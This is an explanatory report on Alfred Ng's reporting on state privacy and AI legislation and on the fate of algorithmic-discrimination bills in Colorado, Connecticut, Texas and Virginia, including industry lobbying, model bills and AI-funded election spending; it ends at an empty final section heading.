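# Alfred Ng's Politico coverage of US state AI bills

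## Who is Alfred Ng, and what is known of his reporting on state AI bills?

Alfred Ng is a journalist who joined Politico in June 2022 to cover data privacy. He came from The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates the technology industry. A month before he left, he and his colleague Todd Feathers published an investigation there into how technology companies lobby state legislatures on privacy bills. He continued to cover that lobbying at Politico. During the same years, many state legislatures began considering bills on artificial intelligence, including its use in automated hiring, lending and other decisions about people's lives.

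A search found no independent publications that credit Ng with a story on a state AI bill. The search was short, so such stories may exist. His Politico articles were not available to read, so the information about them below comes from organisations that cite or quote them.

### Why state legislatures write these laws

US states can pass their own laws on most commercial matters unless federal law prevents it. Little federal law stops them from regulating AI, because Congress has not agreed on a general statute. Fortune (2026) reported that Congress had stalled while states pressed ahead with rules on children's chatbots, employers' use of AI and catastrophic risks, six months after President Trump had warned them against regulating. Privacy legislation followed the same pattern earlier. Two bipartisan federal privacy bills, from 2022 and 2024, failed, and 19 states had passed comprehensive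 privacy laws by December 2024, according to the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund (2025).

Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. For a company that operates nationally, preemption replaces many sets of rules with one, but if the federal rule is weaker, it also removes the stronger state protections. Congress can also preempt state laws without replacing them. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* discusses a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

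Many state AI bills concern algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful differential treatment of, or impact on, a protected group that results from the use of an AI system. One example is a hiring program that ranks women lower because it learned from a firm's past choices. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act of May 2024, was the first law of this type. According to Brookings, it covered "high-risk" systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in them. A consequential decision materially affects a person's access to such things as a job, housing, credit, education or health care. Legislators in other states introduced dozens of similar bills in 2025, according to MultiState's *Consumer Protection Bills Addressing Algorithmic Discrimination*. Colorado repealed and replaced its act in May 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts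 Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

Bills in different states often resemble each other because they are based on the same model bill, a draft meant to be adapted and introduced in several states. Consumer advocates and companies both use model bills. Tech Policy Press' *A New Model for State Privacy Legislation* describes one that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with Consumer Reports. The two groups started with Connecticut's existing privacy law and added protections, because legislators had told them they would rather strengthen a familiar law than adopt a new framework.

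A bill that passes both chambers still needs the governor's signature or enough votes to override a veto, usually two-thirds of each chamber. A sponsor without those votes has to take the governor's objections seriously from the start, so a credible veto threat can force amendments or persuade legislative leaders not to spend time on a bill that will fail anyway. Engine's *How 2025 state legislative sessions grew the AI patchwork* attributes the failure of Connecticut's 2024 AI bill to a veto threat.

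### From crime reporting to the privacy beat

Ng began at the New York Daily News. Politico's hiring announcement, which Talking Biz News published, lists him as an engagement editor and freelance reporter there, while The Markup describes him as a reporter on police and crime. At the technology site CNET, he covered cybersecurity, privacy and politics and hosted a daily podcast. He then became an enterprise reporter at The Markup, covering privacy and surveillance. Much of his work there was about the trade in phone location data, including the role of the family tracking app Life360 as a supplier.

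In Politico's announcement, managing editor Clea Benson said Ng would start on June 28 and cover the "politics and policy battles around data privacy", including the ways companies profit from consumers' information, the efforts in Congress to rein them in, and the sale of Americans' data to other governments. She mentioned neither AI nor state legislatures, though Ng did go on to cover state legislatures. An undated speaker's biography from USENIX, a computing association, also calls him Politico's privacy reporter.

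### The 2022 investigation of privacy lobbying

In an earlier solo investigation for The Markup, Feathers found that 14 of 20 state privacy bills either used the same industry-backed framework as Virginia's new law or were even weaker.

In their joint investigation, *Tech industry groups are watering down attempts at privacy regulation*, Feathers and Ng (2022) covered all 31 states that had considered consumer privacy legislation since 2021. They read public hearing testimony, written comments and lobbying records, and interviewed legislators. From the lobbying records, they counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms that actively represented Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft or either of two industry groups, TechNet and the State Privacy and Security Coalition, while the legislature was considering privacy legislation.

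The total of 445 counts both individuals and firms, and it includes lobbyists who had a relevant client at the relevant time, whether or not they worked on the privacy bill. Many states do not require lobbyists to disclose which bills they work on, so a narrower count was often impossible, and some of the 445 were probably working on other legislation. But several states had no up-to-date records, so Feathers and Ng called the total a likely undercount. The timing is more telling than the total, since many of the lobbyists registered for the first time in the weeks just before or after a privacy bill appeared.

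The names on the registers also suggested coordination. Seventy-five of the lobbyists had ties to one firm, Politicom Law of Sausalito, California, and Politicom-affiliated lobbyists worked for Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 21 states. In Colorado, where disclosures do identify the bills lobbyists work on, the five companies had 15 lobbyists on the 2021 privacy bill (the article gives 16 a paragraph later), and five of those lobbyists had Politicom ties.

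Feathers and Ng's reporting is best supported on who drafted the bills, because sponsors told them on the record. Dave Marsden, the Virginia state senator behind that state's privacy law, confirmed that an Amazon lobbyist wrote its first draft, a connection the news site Protocol had reported earlier. In Utah, Senator Kirk Cullimore recalled that a constituent, a lawyer for technology companies in California, phoned him in late 2019 and then sent him suggested language. Cullimore introduced it as a bill. During the 2021 and 2022 sessions, the five companies had 23 active lobbyists in Utah, 13 of them new to the state. A lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition helped Cullimore present substitute text at a hearing. Consumer Reports was the only advocacy group that asked for stronger protections in the public hearings. The governor signed the bill in March 2022.

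Virginia's law then became the industry's model bill. The State Privacy and Security Coalition asked Hawaii's legislators to kill a bill that departed from it, TechNet recommended that Vermont look to Virginia's experience, and the Internet Association urged Minnesota to "mirror" the law. All three bills had stalled by the time the investigation appeared, though this doesn't show that the lobbying stopped them. The companies wanted much the same terms everywhere: no private lawsuits against violators, a narrow definition of "selling" data, and a system in which consumers opt out of tracking one website at a time.

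Some of this influence was hard for legislators to see. Microsoft commented on Alaska's privacy bill, as did a trade group it had founded and four others it belonged to. For a Minnesota hearing in September 2021, the bill's sponsor invited two outside experts. One was the coalition's former general counsel, listed at the hearing only as a lawyer at DLA Piper. The other came from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that takes money from all five companies and that Marsden had also relied on for neutral answers. The Forum told The Markup that large technology companies supplied a "small percentage" of its funding and that donors did not set its agenda. Feathers and Ng pointed out that technology companies made up more than 75 percent of its listed funders, and that two unnamed donors had provided 66 percent of its grants and contributions in 2020. Both accounts could be true, because the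 75 percent figure measures the number of funders, not how much they gave. This part of the investigation is also relevant to AI bills because the Forum later facilitated the Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of state officials.

Microsoft declined to comment on the findings, and Apple and Amazon did not respond. Google and Facebook said they did not share every position of the groups they supported. Andrew Kingman, spokesman for the State Privacy and Security Coalition, wrote that consumers deserved clear regulations and businesses needed predictability.

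Feathers and Ng wrote that secrecy and weak disclosure laws made it impossible to measure what the lobbying achieved. Maureen Mahoney, a former Consumer Reports analyst, described to them a plausible mechanism, in which a legislator who wants a bill to move hears from one or two advocates and from 20 lobbyists who threaten to kill it unless they get their edit. Marsden instead blamed the privacy groups, calling them "asleep at the switch". The industry did not always win. The Washington Privacy Act, for which technology companies had supplied draft language, failed several years in a row against opposition from local privacy and consumer groups.

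The Register (2022) and IAPP's *Big Tech deploys lobbyists to states considering consumer privacy legislation* summarised the investigation for technology and privacy professionals. Campaigners kept using the investigation's main figure. EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund repeated it in January 2025 with the warning about an undercount. Color of Change's *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws* (2025) repeats it without that warning, as evidence of a strategy to "flood the zone".

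### Politico stories by Ng, and by others

In their footnotes, EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund credit Ng with three Politico stories, all on privacy laws. The earliest, from June 2023, is "How Montana Passed the Strongest Privacy Law Among Red States". They cite it where they argue that lobbyists pushed Virginia's law in Republican states. Their scorecard gives Montana's law only a D, but that is consistent with the headline, since Texas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Indiana, Utah, Tennessee and Iowa all got an F.

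In May 2024 Ng wrote about an alliance of state lawmakers against technology lobbyists. Monique Priestley, a Vermont representative with a strong privacy bill of her own, had invited legislators from Maine, Maryland, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Montana to a hearing in April to describe the lobbying they had faced. Priestley told Politico the biggest thing she had learned was that "Big Tech has a playbook". Local businesses denied coordinating their opposition with the technology companies. The legislature passed Priestley's bill, which would have let people sue, but Governor Phil Scott vetoed it in June. The House voted overwhelmingly to override the veto, but the Senate fell a few votes short.

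The third story, "The Man Quietly Rewriting American Privacy Law" (September 2024), profiles Andrew Kingman and bears directly on the Vermont denials. According to EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Politico obtained an email in which a lobbyist for the State Privacy and Security Coalition coordinated opposition to the bill with Vermont business groups, including the state's Chamber of Commerce and its ski areas association. The lobbyist also held weekly calls with Vermont business organisations until the session ended. Politico found that the coalition had opposed or weakened strong privacy bills, or supported bills close to the industry model, in at least 32 states. In Kentucky, a coalition lobbyist worked against Senator Whitney Westerfield's bill because it gave people the right to sue. The email and calls are better evidence of coordination than a count of registered lobbyists, but the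 two groups describing them campaign for stronger laws and have reason to select details that help their case.

Other writers covered AI in the states for Politico during these years. Brendan Bordelon wrote a September 2023 story on AI lobbyists in state capitals. Mallory Culhane interviewed James Maroney, the state senator behind Connecticut's AI bill, for a podcast in March 2024. Grace Gedye and Matt Scherer wrote an opinion article the same year.

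## What did the state AI bills require, and what became of them?

In 2024 and 2025, legislators in Colorado, Connecticut, Texas and Virginia tried to pass broad laws against algorithmic discrimination. Only Colorado's bill became law in its original form, and the state repealed it before it took effect. Texas enacted a much narrower version, and Virginia's governor vetoed that state's bill. Connecticut passed a different law in 2026 after two failed attempts.

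### What the Colorado AI Act required

*The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, a Future of Privacy Forum policy brief (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), lists the eight areas in which the Colorado law regulated high-risk systems: education, employment, lending and other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. An AI output counted as a "substantial factor" in a decision if it helped make the decision and could change the outcome. A company therefore could not avoid the law just by having a person sign off on the machine's recommendation. State privacy laws usually apply only to firms above a certain size or volume of data, but this act had no such threshold.

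Suppose the act had taken effect and an employer with 200 staff bought a résumé-screening tool that scores every applicant. The hiring manager reads only the 50 highest-scoring résumés. A low score can keep someone from getting the job, so the tool would be high-risk under the act. The vendor would be the developer and the employer the deployer. If the employer substantially modified the tool and created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination, it would take on a developer's duties too.

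Both companies would have to use reasonable care to protect applicants from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. This rule is weaker than a ban, because an employer whose tool ranked women lower would not automatically have broken the law. It might still have taken sensible precautions. A company that met the act's specific requirements also gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, meaning a court would assume it had been careful unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

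The vendor would mostly have to disclose information. It would have to give the employer a summary of the training data, the tool's known limitations, a description of how it had tested for discrimination, and instructions for use and monitoring. It would also have to publish a statement about its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If it learned that the tool had probably caused discrimination, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and its known customers. Industry groups fought this last requirement, arguing that developers can't easily find out what happens when a customer uses their product.

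The employer would have more to do. It would need a risk management program that specified its principles, processes and staff. Every year, and within 90 days of any substantial modification, it would have to complete an impact assessment covering the tool's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and monitoring. It would also have to check annually that the tool was not discriminating, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general. But the act did not prescribe a test for bias, so the employer could choose its own measure. Civil society groups thought this gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair.

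Applicants would learn about the tool no later than when the employer used it on them. Rejected applicants would receive the main reasons for the decision, including how much the tool contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. They could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if it was technically feasible and in the applicant's interest.

Employers with fewer than 50 full-time staff could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the public statement if they did not train the tool on their own data. James Maroney, the Connecticut senator whose bill was the template for Colorado's, defended this kind of exemption by arguing that small firms have limited resources and often buy hiring tools off the shelf. But an off-the-shelf tool can be just as biased at a small firm as at a large one. Rice and colleagues contrast the exemption with a 2023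 case in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for using off-the-shelf AI without adequate testing.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so the rejected applicant could not sue under it. A company could defend itself by showing that it had found and fixed the violation and that it followed a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun (2024) that the enforcement provisions were "very weak" and the small-business exemption "way too broad". He still thought the bill was as good as he could hope for, given its origins in a company's model bill.

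### A signature "with reservations"

Supporters of the act argued that AI systems were already discriminating in background checks, résumé screening and car insurance pricing. Most lawyers agree that civil rights law applies to these systems in theory, but civil rights experts told legislators and the press that the law had fallen far behind the technology.

The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, called the lawmaking "rushed". The bill did move quickly through the House, arriving on May 3, 2024, and passing on May 8 by 41 votes to 22 (Colorado General Assembly, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The association also objected to the right of appeal. It argued that applicants would not know whether discrimination had caused a rejection, so they would appeal any decision they disliked. That may be true, but applicants who had to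 prove discrimination before appealing could hardly ever use the right.

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed the bill on May 17, 2024. He wrote to legislators that he was signing "with reservations" because the law created "a complex compliance regime", according to Pluribus News' *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*. He feared that it would hurt Colorado's technology industry and that a patchwork of state laws would hold back innovation and competition. In the same letter, he asked Congress for a federal approach that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens", which R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* noted with approval. He told reporters that he was comfortable signing because the act would not apply until February 2026, which left time to improve it.

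Polis also wanted the law to focus on intentional discrimination. The act appeared to cover disparate impact as well, where a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group. This disagreement matters more than most of the others because a résumé tool has no intentions and the employer that buys it usually means no harm, so a rule that requires intent would miss the typical case of a biased algorithm. But dropping that requirement exposes companies to claims over patterns they did not know about, which is why the act's drafters imposed a duty of care instead of strict liability.

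### Delay, a lawsuit and a replacement

Within a month of the signing, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, publicly committed to revising the act. They wanted a narrower definition of AI, a lighter burden on small firms that only use it, and investigations after the fact instead of advance disclosure.

Colorado took two years to narrow its AI law. Amendments stalled in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis called that August, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). In the last days of the special session, Rodriguez proposed moving the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, and the legislature agreed. Polis then convened a working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts to negotiate a replacement.

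On April 9, 2026, before the working group's bill had reached the legislature, xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, sued Colorado in federal court. It claimed that the act violated the First Amendment and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Two weeks later, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and Weiser agreed the same day to temporarily not enforce the act. On April 27, the court issued a temporary restraining order (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

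Andy Jung of the advocacy group TechFreedom, writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, counted this as the Justice Department's first win against a state AI law. But as Arnold & Porter explain, enforcement stopped because a new bill was likely to supersede the act, and the pause did not settle whether the act was constitutional.

The legislature took up that bill, SB 26-189, on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14. It passed even faster than the 2024 act and with far less opposition. Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. Rodriguez, who sponsored both bills, told CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) that the first was "pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been "a little bit ahead of my time". His co-sponsor, Senate President James Rashad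 Coleman, recalled applying for a job as Rashad and hearing nothing, then applying again two weeks later as James and getting it. He wanted to ensure that technology did not discriminate in the same way.

### What Colorado's new law removed and kept

The new law drops the duty of reasonable care. The employer with the résumé tool no longer needs a risk management program, an impact assessment or an annual review. Neither the employer nor the vendor has to report discrimination to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) counts these among the "important safety and testing requirements" that Coloradans lost.

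Most of the applicant's rights survive in some form. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires the employer to tell applicants about the tool before using it, though a prominent public notice near where they apply is enough. If the tool materially influences a rejection, the employer has 30 days to explain its role in plain language. The applicant can then ask which data the tool used, correct factual errors and request a human review.

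The new law is stricter than the old one about what counts as human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not default to the tool's output. But the employer only has to offer a review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the right of correction does not cover scores or predictions. An applicant could make the employer fix a wrong graduation date, but not a low score the tool calculated from accurate data.

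Existing anti-discrimination law now takes the place of the duty of care. The new law confirms that both vendor and employer can be liable under existing law, divides liability between them according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's discrimination onto the other. Applicants who suspect discrimination can still bring a claim under existing law, but employers no longer have to look for discrimination before anyone complains.

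The 2024 act covered AI systems, while the new law covers any technology that processes personal data and computes something like a score or a ranking, so it may include older scoring software. It applies only if the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. Unlike the 2024 act, the new law doesn't cover legal services. It also exempts most health-care providers, except in their role as employers, and treats insurers that already follow Colorado's rules on algorithms as compliant.

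The attorney general is still the only one who can enforce these requirements. Until 2030, he must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if he thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first fiscal year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law that covers employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

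The law applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave in late November in *A view from DC*. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, that xAI's lawsuit could delay it, although the new law removed many of the provisions in dispute. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked the attorney general to give businesses at least 12 months after the final rules appear. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, and Crenshaw objected that this promise would not bind the department later.

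### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological reasons. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission argued that such distortion could deceive customers who expect accurate answers. It named Colorado's act as a law that "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to suit the state's ideology (FTC, 2026). On this view, a company could obey Colorado's act only by breaking federal law, which would override the act.

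The proposed statement acknowledges that Colorado had since rewritten its law, but says the new version raises "many of the same concerns." Its main objection is that the liability provisions pressure developers to alter what their models produce.

This objection is weaker against the new law than against the old one. The 2024 act created a separate duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, while the new law mostly confirms that a company remains liable under anti-discrimination law when software influences its decision. If that forces a model to be inaccurate, so does ordinary civil rights law whenever an employer relies on a model. The objection has some merit where a prediction is accurate on average but still disadvantages a protected group, because a developer might change the output to reduce its legal risk. But a policy statement does not bind the courts, which would have to decide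 whether the conflict is real.

### Connecticut, Texas and Virginia

Colorado took its framework from Maroney's Senate Bill 2 in Connecticut and added a requirement that developers report discrimination to the attorney general. SB 2 passed the Connecticut Senate in 2024 and 2025, but stalled in the House both times under the threat of a veto from Governor Ned Lamont, a fellow Democrat who worried about holding back innovation.

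In 2026 Connecticut finally enacted an AI law through Senate Bill 5, whose official title concerns online safety. Its hiring provisions are far more modest than those proposed in SB 2. According to Arnold & Porter, an employer cannot use the involvement of an automated tool as a defense against a discrimination claim, but a court may treat the employer's own testing for bias as a mitigating factor. Testing is therefore voluntary, whereas Colorado's 2024 act would have required an annual review. The Connecticut law also regulates chatbots, requires markers showing the origin of AI-generated media, and protects whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced models.

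Texas narrowed its bill before passing it. The first version of the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), HB 1709 of December 2024, took the broad Colorado approach. Its replacement, HB 149, was introduced in March 2025 and became law that June. Under HB 149, a discrimination claim requires both an adverse outcome and intent to discriminate, the limit that Polis had wanted for Colorado. If a Texas employer's résumé tool ranks women lower and nobody meant it to, the employer has not violated TRAIGA, though it may have violated older employment law.

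Virginia's HB 2094 would also have placed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk systems. It passed the legislature, but Republican Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March 2025 as "burdensome" to the industry. In 2026, Virginia's legislators put off most of their AI bills until 2027.

These governors came from both parties and made much the same case. They argued that compliance would cost too much, especially for smaller firms, and that a state acting alone would lose business to others. The second argument is difficult to test because none of the broad laws ever took effect, so nobody could measure how they affected investment or discrimination.

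### Narrower rules, and pressure from Washington

The dozens of algorithmic discrimination bills that MultiState found in 2025 were among a much larger number of AI bills. R Street Institute had observed after Colorado's first signing that almost every state was moving forward with some AI measure. By 2026, the laws that passed tended to address one use of AI at a time. Besides SB 26-189, Colorado enacted a law on chatbot safety. Utah had already narrowed its disclosure rules in 2025 and added protection for companies that follow recognised compliance frameworks.

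California is a partial exception. Its privacy rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, and they let people opt out of such decisions, which Colorado's new law does not. But the rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law, which may leave many automated systems uncovered.

In June 2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to add a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a federal budget bill. Colorado Governor Jared Polis supported the moratorium, but his attorney general joined 39 others in opposing it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

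President Trump then turned to the executive branch. His December 2025 order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and gave several agencies tasks to complete by March 11, 2026. The Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws, which could lead those states to lose federal broadband money, and the FTC was to explain how consumer protection law might override them. Jung reported that by late June only the Justice Department had met its deadline. He also noted that lawsuits can attack only one state law at a time and that the government must show each is invalid, so broad preemption has to come from Congress.

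The most detailed proposal Jung describes is the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in draft in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models. States could still regulate how businesses use AI, so Colorado could probably keep its requirements for the employer with the résumé tool, but its requirements for the vendor would be more open to challenge. The draft met immediate resistance from the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

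## How did companies lobby, and how did lawmakers coordinate across states?

Technology companies took different sides on the state AI bills. Workday, a large seller of human resources software, wrote a model bill and promoted it to legislators. The Consumer Technology Association campaigned against a Connecticut bill that shared some of Workday's wording. Legislators in different states exchanged drafts and compared what lobbyists were telling them.

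### Workday's model bill

Workday sells AI hiring tools, and more than half of the Fortune 500 use its software, so it had a direct interest in which tools states regulated. It was also fighting a lawsuit by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and got none. Workday says the suit has no merit.

The Record obtained a copy of the model bill, marked confidential. In *How software giant Workday is driving state legislation to regulate AI*, Suzanne Smalley reported that passages in it closely matched bills introduced in early 2024 in California, Connecticut, Illinois, New York, Rhode Island and Washington. Workday said it had not lobbied on AI in Illinois or Rhode Island. Bills there could still match the model bill, because legislators also copy from each other.

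Some sponsors openly acknowledged Workday's role. Maroney said he had considered the company's ideas after its executives sent him the model bill. Clyde Shavers, a Washington state representative, said he had worked with Workday and other technology companies on his bill. In California, Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan quoted the Workday lobbyist Chandler Morse when she announced her bill. He was "pleased to have contributed to its development".

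Critics objected most to the phrase "the controlling factor". Under the model, the rules covered only a tool that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or modified, to be the controlling factor in a consequential decision. The Colorado AI Act's "substantial factor" test was broader. Under Workday's wording, the vendor of a résumé-screening tool could market it as an aid to the hiring manager, and the employer could say the manager controls the decision. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology called this "a loophole that swallows the entire law". Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, added that an employer who claimed the exemption would not even have to tell workers about the tool.

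Workday answered that the law should distinguish between a system that makes the decision and an informed person who uses its output and remains accountable. The distinction is reasonable, but somebody has to check which case applies to a company. The model bill required no independent audit and relied on impact assessments, which companies write themselves and which Workday called a "tried and tested tool".

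Workday also opposed private lawsuits. It endorsed California's bill after legislators removed the right to sue, according to *First state attempts to regulate AI have mile-wide self-reporting loopholes* (Bedayn, Haigh and colleagues, 2024). Workday argued that judges, many of whom lack technical expertise, would reach inconsistent results. Sorelle Friedler, who studies AI bias at Haverford College, replied that Americans generally assert their rights by suing. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed the bill because it feared that impact assessments could become public in litigation.

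### The ACLU's comparison of bill texts

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, later tested The Record's finding. The researchers collected 1,804 state and federal bills on AI and automated decisions, introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. They split each bill into sentences and compared those of at least ten words with the sentences of three model bills. The more insertions and deletions needed to turn one sentence into the other, the lower the pair scored. They called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences scored 80 percent or more against sentences in the bill.

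Nine state bills met that standard for Workday's model: three from 2023, five from 2024 and one from early 2025. The results largely matched The Record's, except that they included Oklahoma's HB 3835 and excluded Connecticut's SB 2, which fell short of the threshold.

The Connecticut result does not show that The Record was wrong. Pham and colleagues trimmed bills longer than 5,000 words to the passages around their search terms. They also used only the latest version of each bill, while Smalley had examined SB 2 when Maroney was still revising it. And a ten-sentence threshold measures how much text a bill shares with a model, not how much that text matters. A legislator could copy only the "controlling factor" sentence and still exempt most hiring tools.

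Companies' drafts circulated, and so did model bills from other organizations. Twelve bills, several of them in Congress, resembled a model from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Four resembled one from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model laws for state legislators. These counts do not show who copied whom. Four of the bills that match the Lawyers' Committee model date from 2023, and the committee released its model only that December, so some of the shared language probably came from earlier bills.

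Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the decline in Workday matches. Their data for 2025 cover only three and a half months, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. The ACLU also had a position in this debate. One of its lawyers criticised Workday's model in The Record's article, and the organisation endorsed a bill in Congress that closely follows the Lawyers' Committee's bill.

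### The campaign against Connecticut's bill

The Consumer Technology Association, which has about 1,300 members and runs the CES trade show, wanted SB 2 defeated. On its campaign page, *Protecting Innovation*, it argued that the bill would impose duties on companies far outside Connecticut, force developers to disclose confidential information and hold them to a vague standard of care. It asked residents to urge their legislators to vote no. According to Government Technology, the association had spent about $269,000 on lobbying at the State Capitol since 2021, some of it presumably before SB 2 existed.

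The association said it wanted Congress to write national rules instead. Maroney replied, "Saying you want Congress to make regulations is saying you want no regulation." When Connecticut took up SB 5, the association's leaders, Shapiro and Fabrizio, again asked for changes. They wanted the chatbot rules to leave out business tools and the health data rules to follow federal standards.

Maroney also faced critics who thought his bill was too friendly to industry. Unions and academics told Bedayn and colleagues that the Connecticut and Colorado bills depended too much on companies reporting their own discrimination. The Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, opposed Colorado's bill in 2024 for this reason. Maroney complained that articles accused him and Giovanni Capriglione, the sponsor of the Texas bill, of promoting "industry-written bills" when the industry was spending so much to defeat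 them.

His reply is partly fair, but it treats the industry as a single party. Workday could gain from a bill with a narrow scope and no private lawsuits, while other companies preferred no bill at all. Workday's draft could therefore have shaped SB 2 despite the heavy spending against the bill. In Virginia, business groups said the state's bill would burden small firms, while some consumer organisations supported its purpose but denounced its loopholes, according to CSIS's *After the Virginia AI Bill Was Vetoed, What’s Next*.

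### The lobbying behind Colorado's delay

More than 100 companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence Robert Rodriguez's bill in Colorado's special session of August 2025, according to an Axios count quoted in Simon's *Colorado’s AI Act*. The legislature has 100 members. *The big winner of the special session?* (Bzdek, 2025) attributes all 150 lobbyists to the technology industry, but the count also includes health care companies.

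Rodriguez's bill would have replaced the Colorado AI Act with simpler disclosure rules. By Sunday, August 24, he thought he had a deal. He had already dropped a requirement that companies list the 20 personal characteristics that most influenced a decision against someone. The negotiations broke down over liability. The bill made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable, so either could have to pay in full for a violation involving both. During the Senate debate, Rodriguez removed the exceptions protecting some companies from this rule. He withdrew the liability change on Monday, but by then the deal had collapsed.

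The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said the proposed deal "fell short", Kiowa County Press reported. Rodriguez then reduced the bill to a delay of the act's start date. After that change, his co-sponsor, Representative Brianna Titone, took her name off the bill and urged colleagues to vote against it. The companies "don't want to be responsible", she said, according to The Colorado Sun (2025). Nearly all the votes against the bill came from Democrats who opposed the delay. The Colorado AFL-CIO, which had once opposed the act, was by then defending it and had joined consumer groups in a brief against weakening or postponing it, according to IAPP.

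Commentators disagreed about who had won. Oduro (2025), in *In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, warned that the industry had gained another legislative session in which to weaken or repeal the act. Simon denied that the delay was an industry victory, noting that the companies had won no exemptions and that the delay was only about two months longer than the one Rodriguez had first offered. Simon also expected the act to be hard to undo. Oduro's warning proved more accurate, since the legislature replaced the act the following May. Lobbying was only one cause, as Polis had wanted changes from the start and a federal lawsuit added pressure in the last weeks.

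### AI money in elections

In August 2025, AI investors and executives set up Leading the Future, a network of political committees and nonprofits. Its committees include super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot coordinate that spending with candidates. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna were among the donors who committed an initial $100 million. The network planned to begin in California, Illinois, New York and Ohio.

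Meta formed two super PACs, one for California and one for state races across the country, and said it was ready to spend tens of millions of dollars on each. In *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules*, Jenkins (2025) compares these sums with the about $120,000 in a committee started in July by Encode AI, a youth-led group that supports regulation.

The AI industry soon funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Leading the Future supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from the AI company Anthropic, supports stronger safeguards. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

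The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York assembly member who ran for Congress. Bores co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on advanced AI models. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters wanted less regulation. It may still have shown other state legislators that sponsoring an AI bill could hurt them politically.

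### How the multistate working group operated

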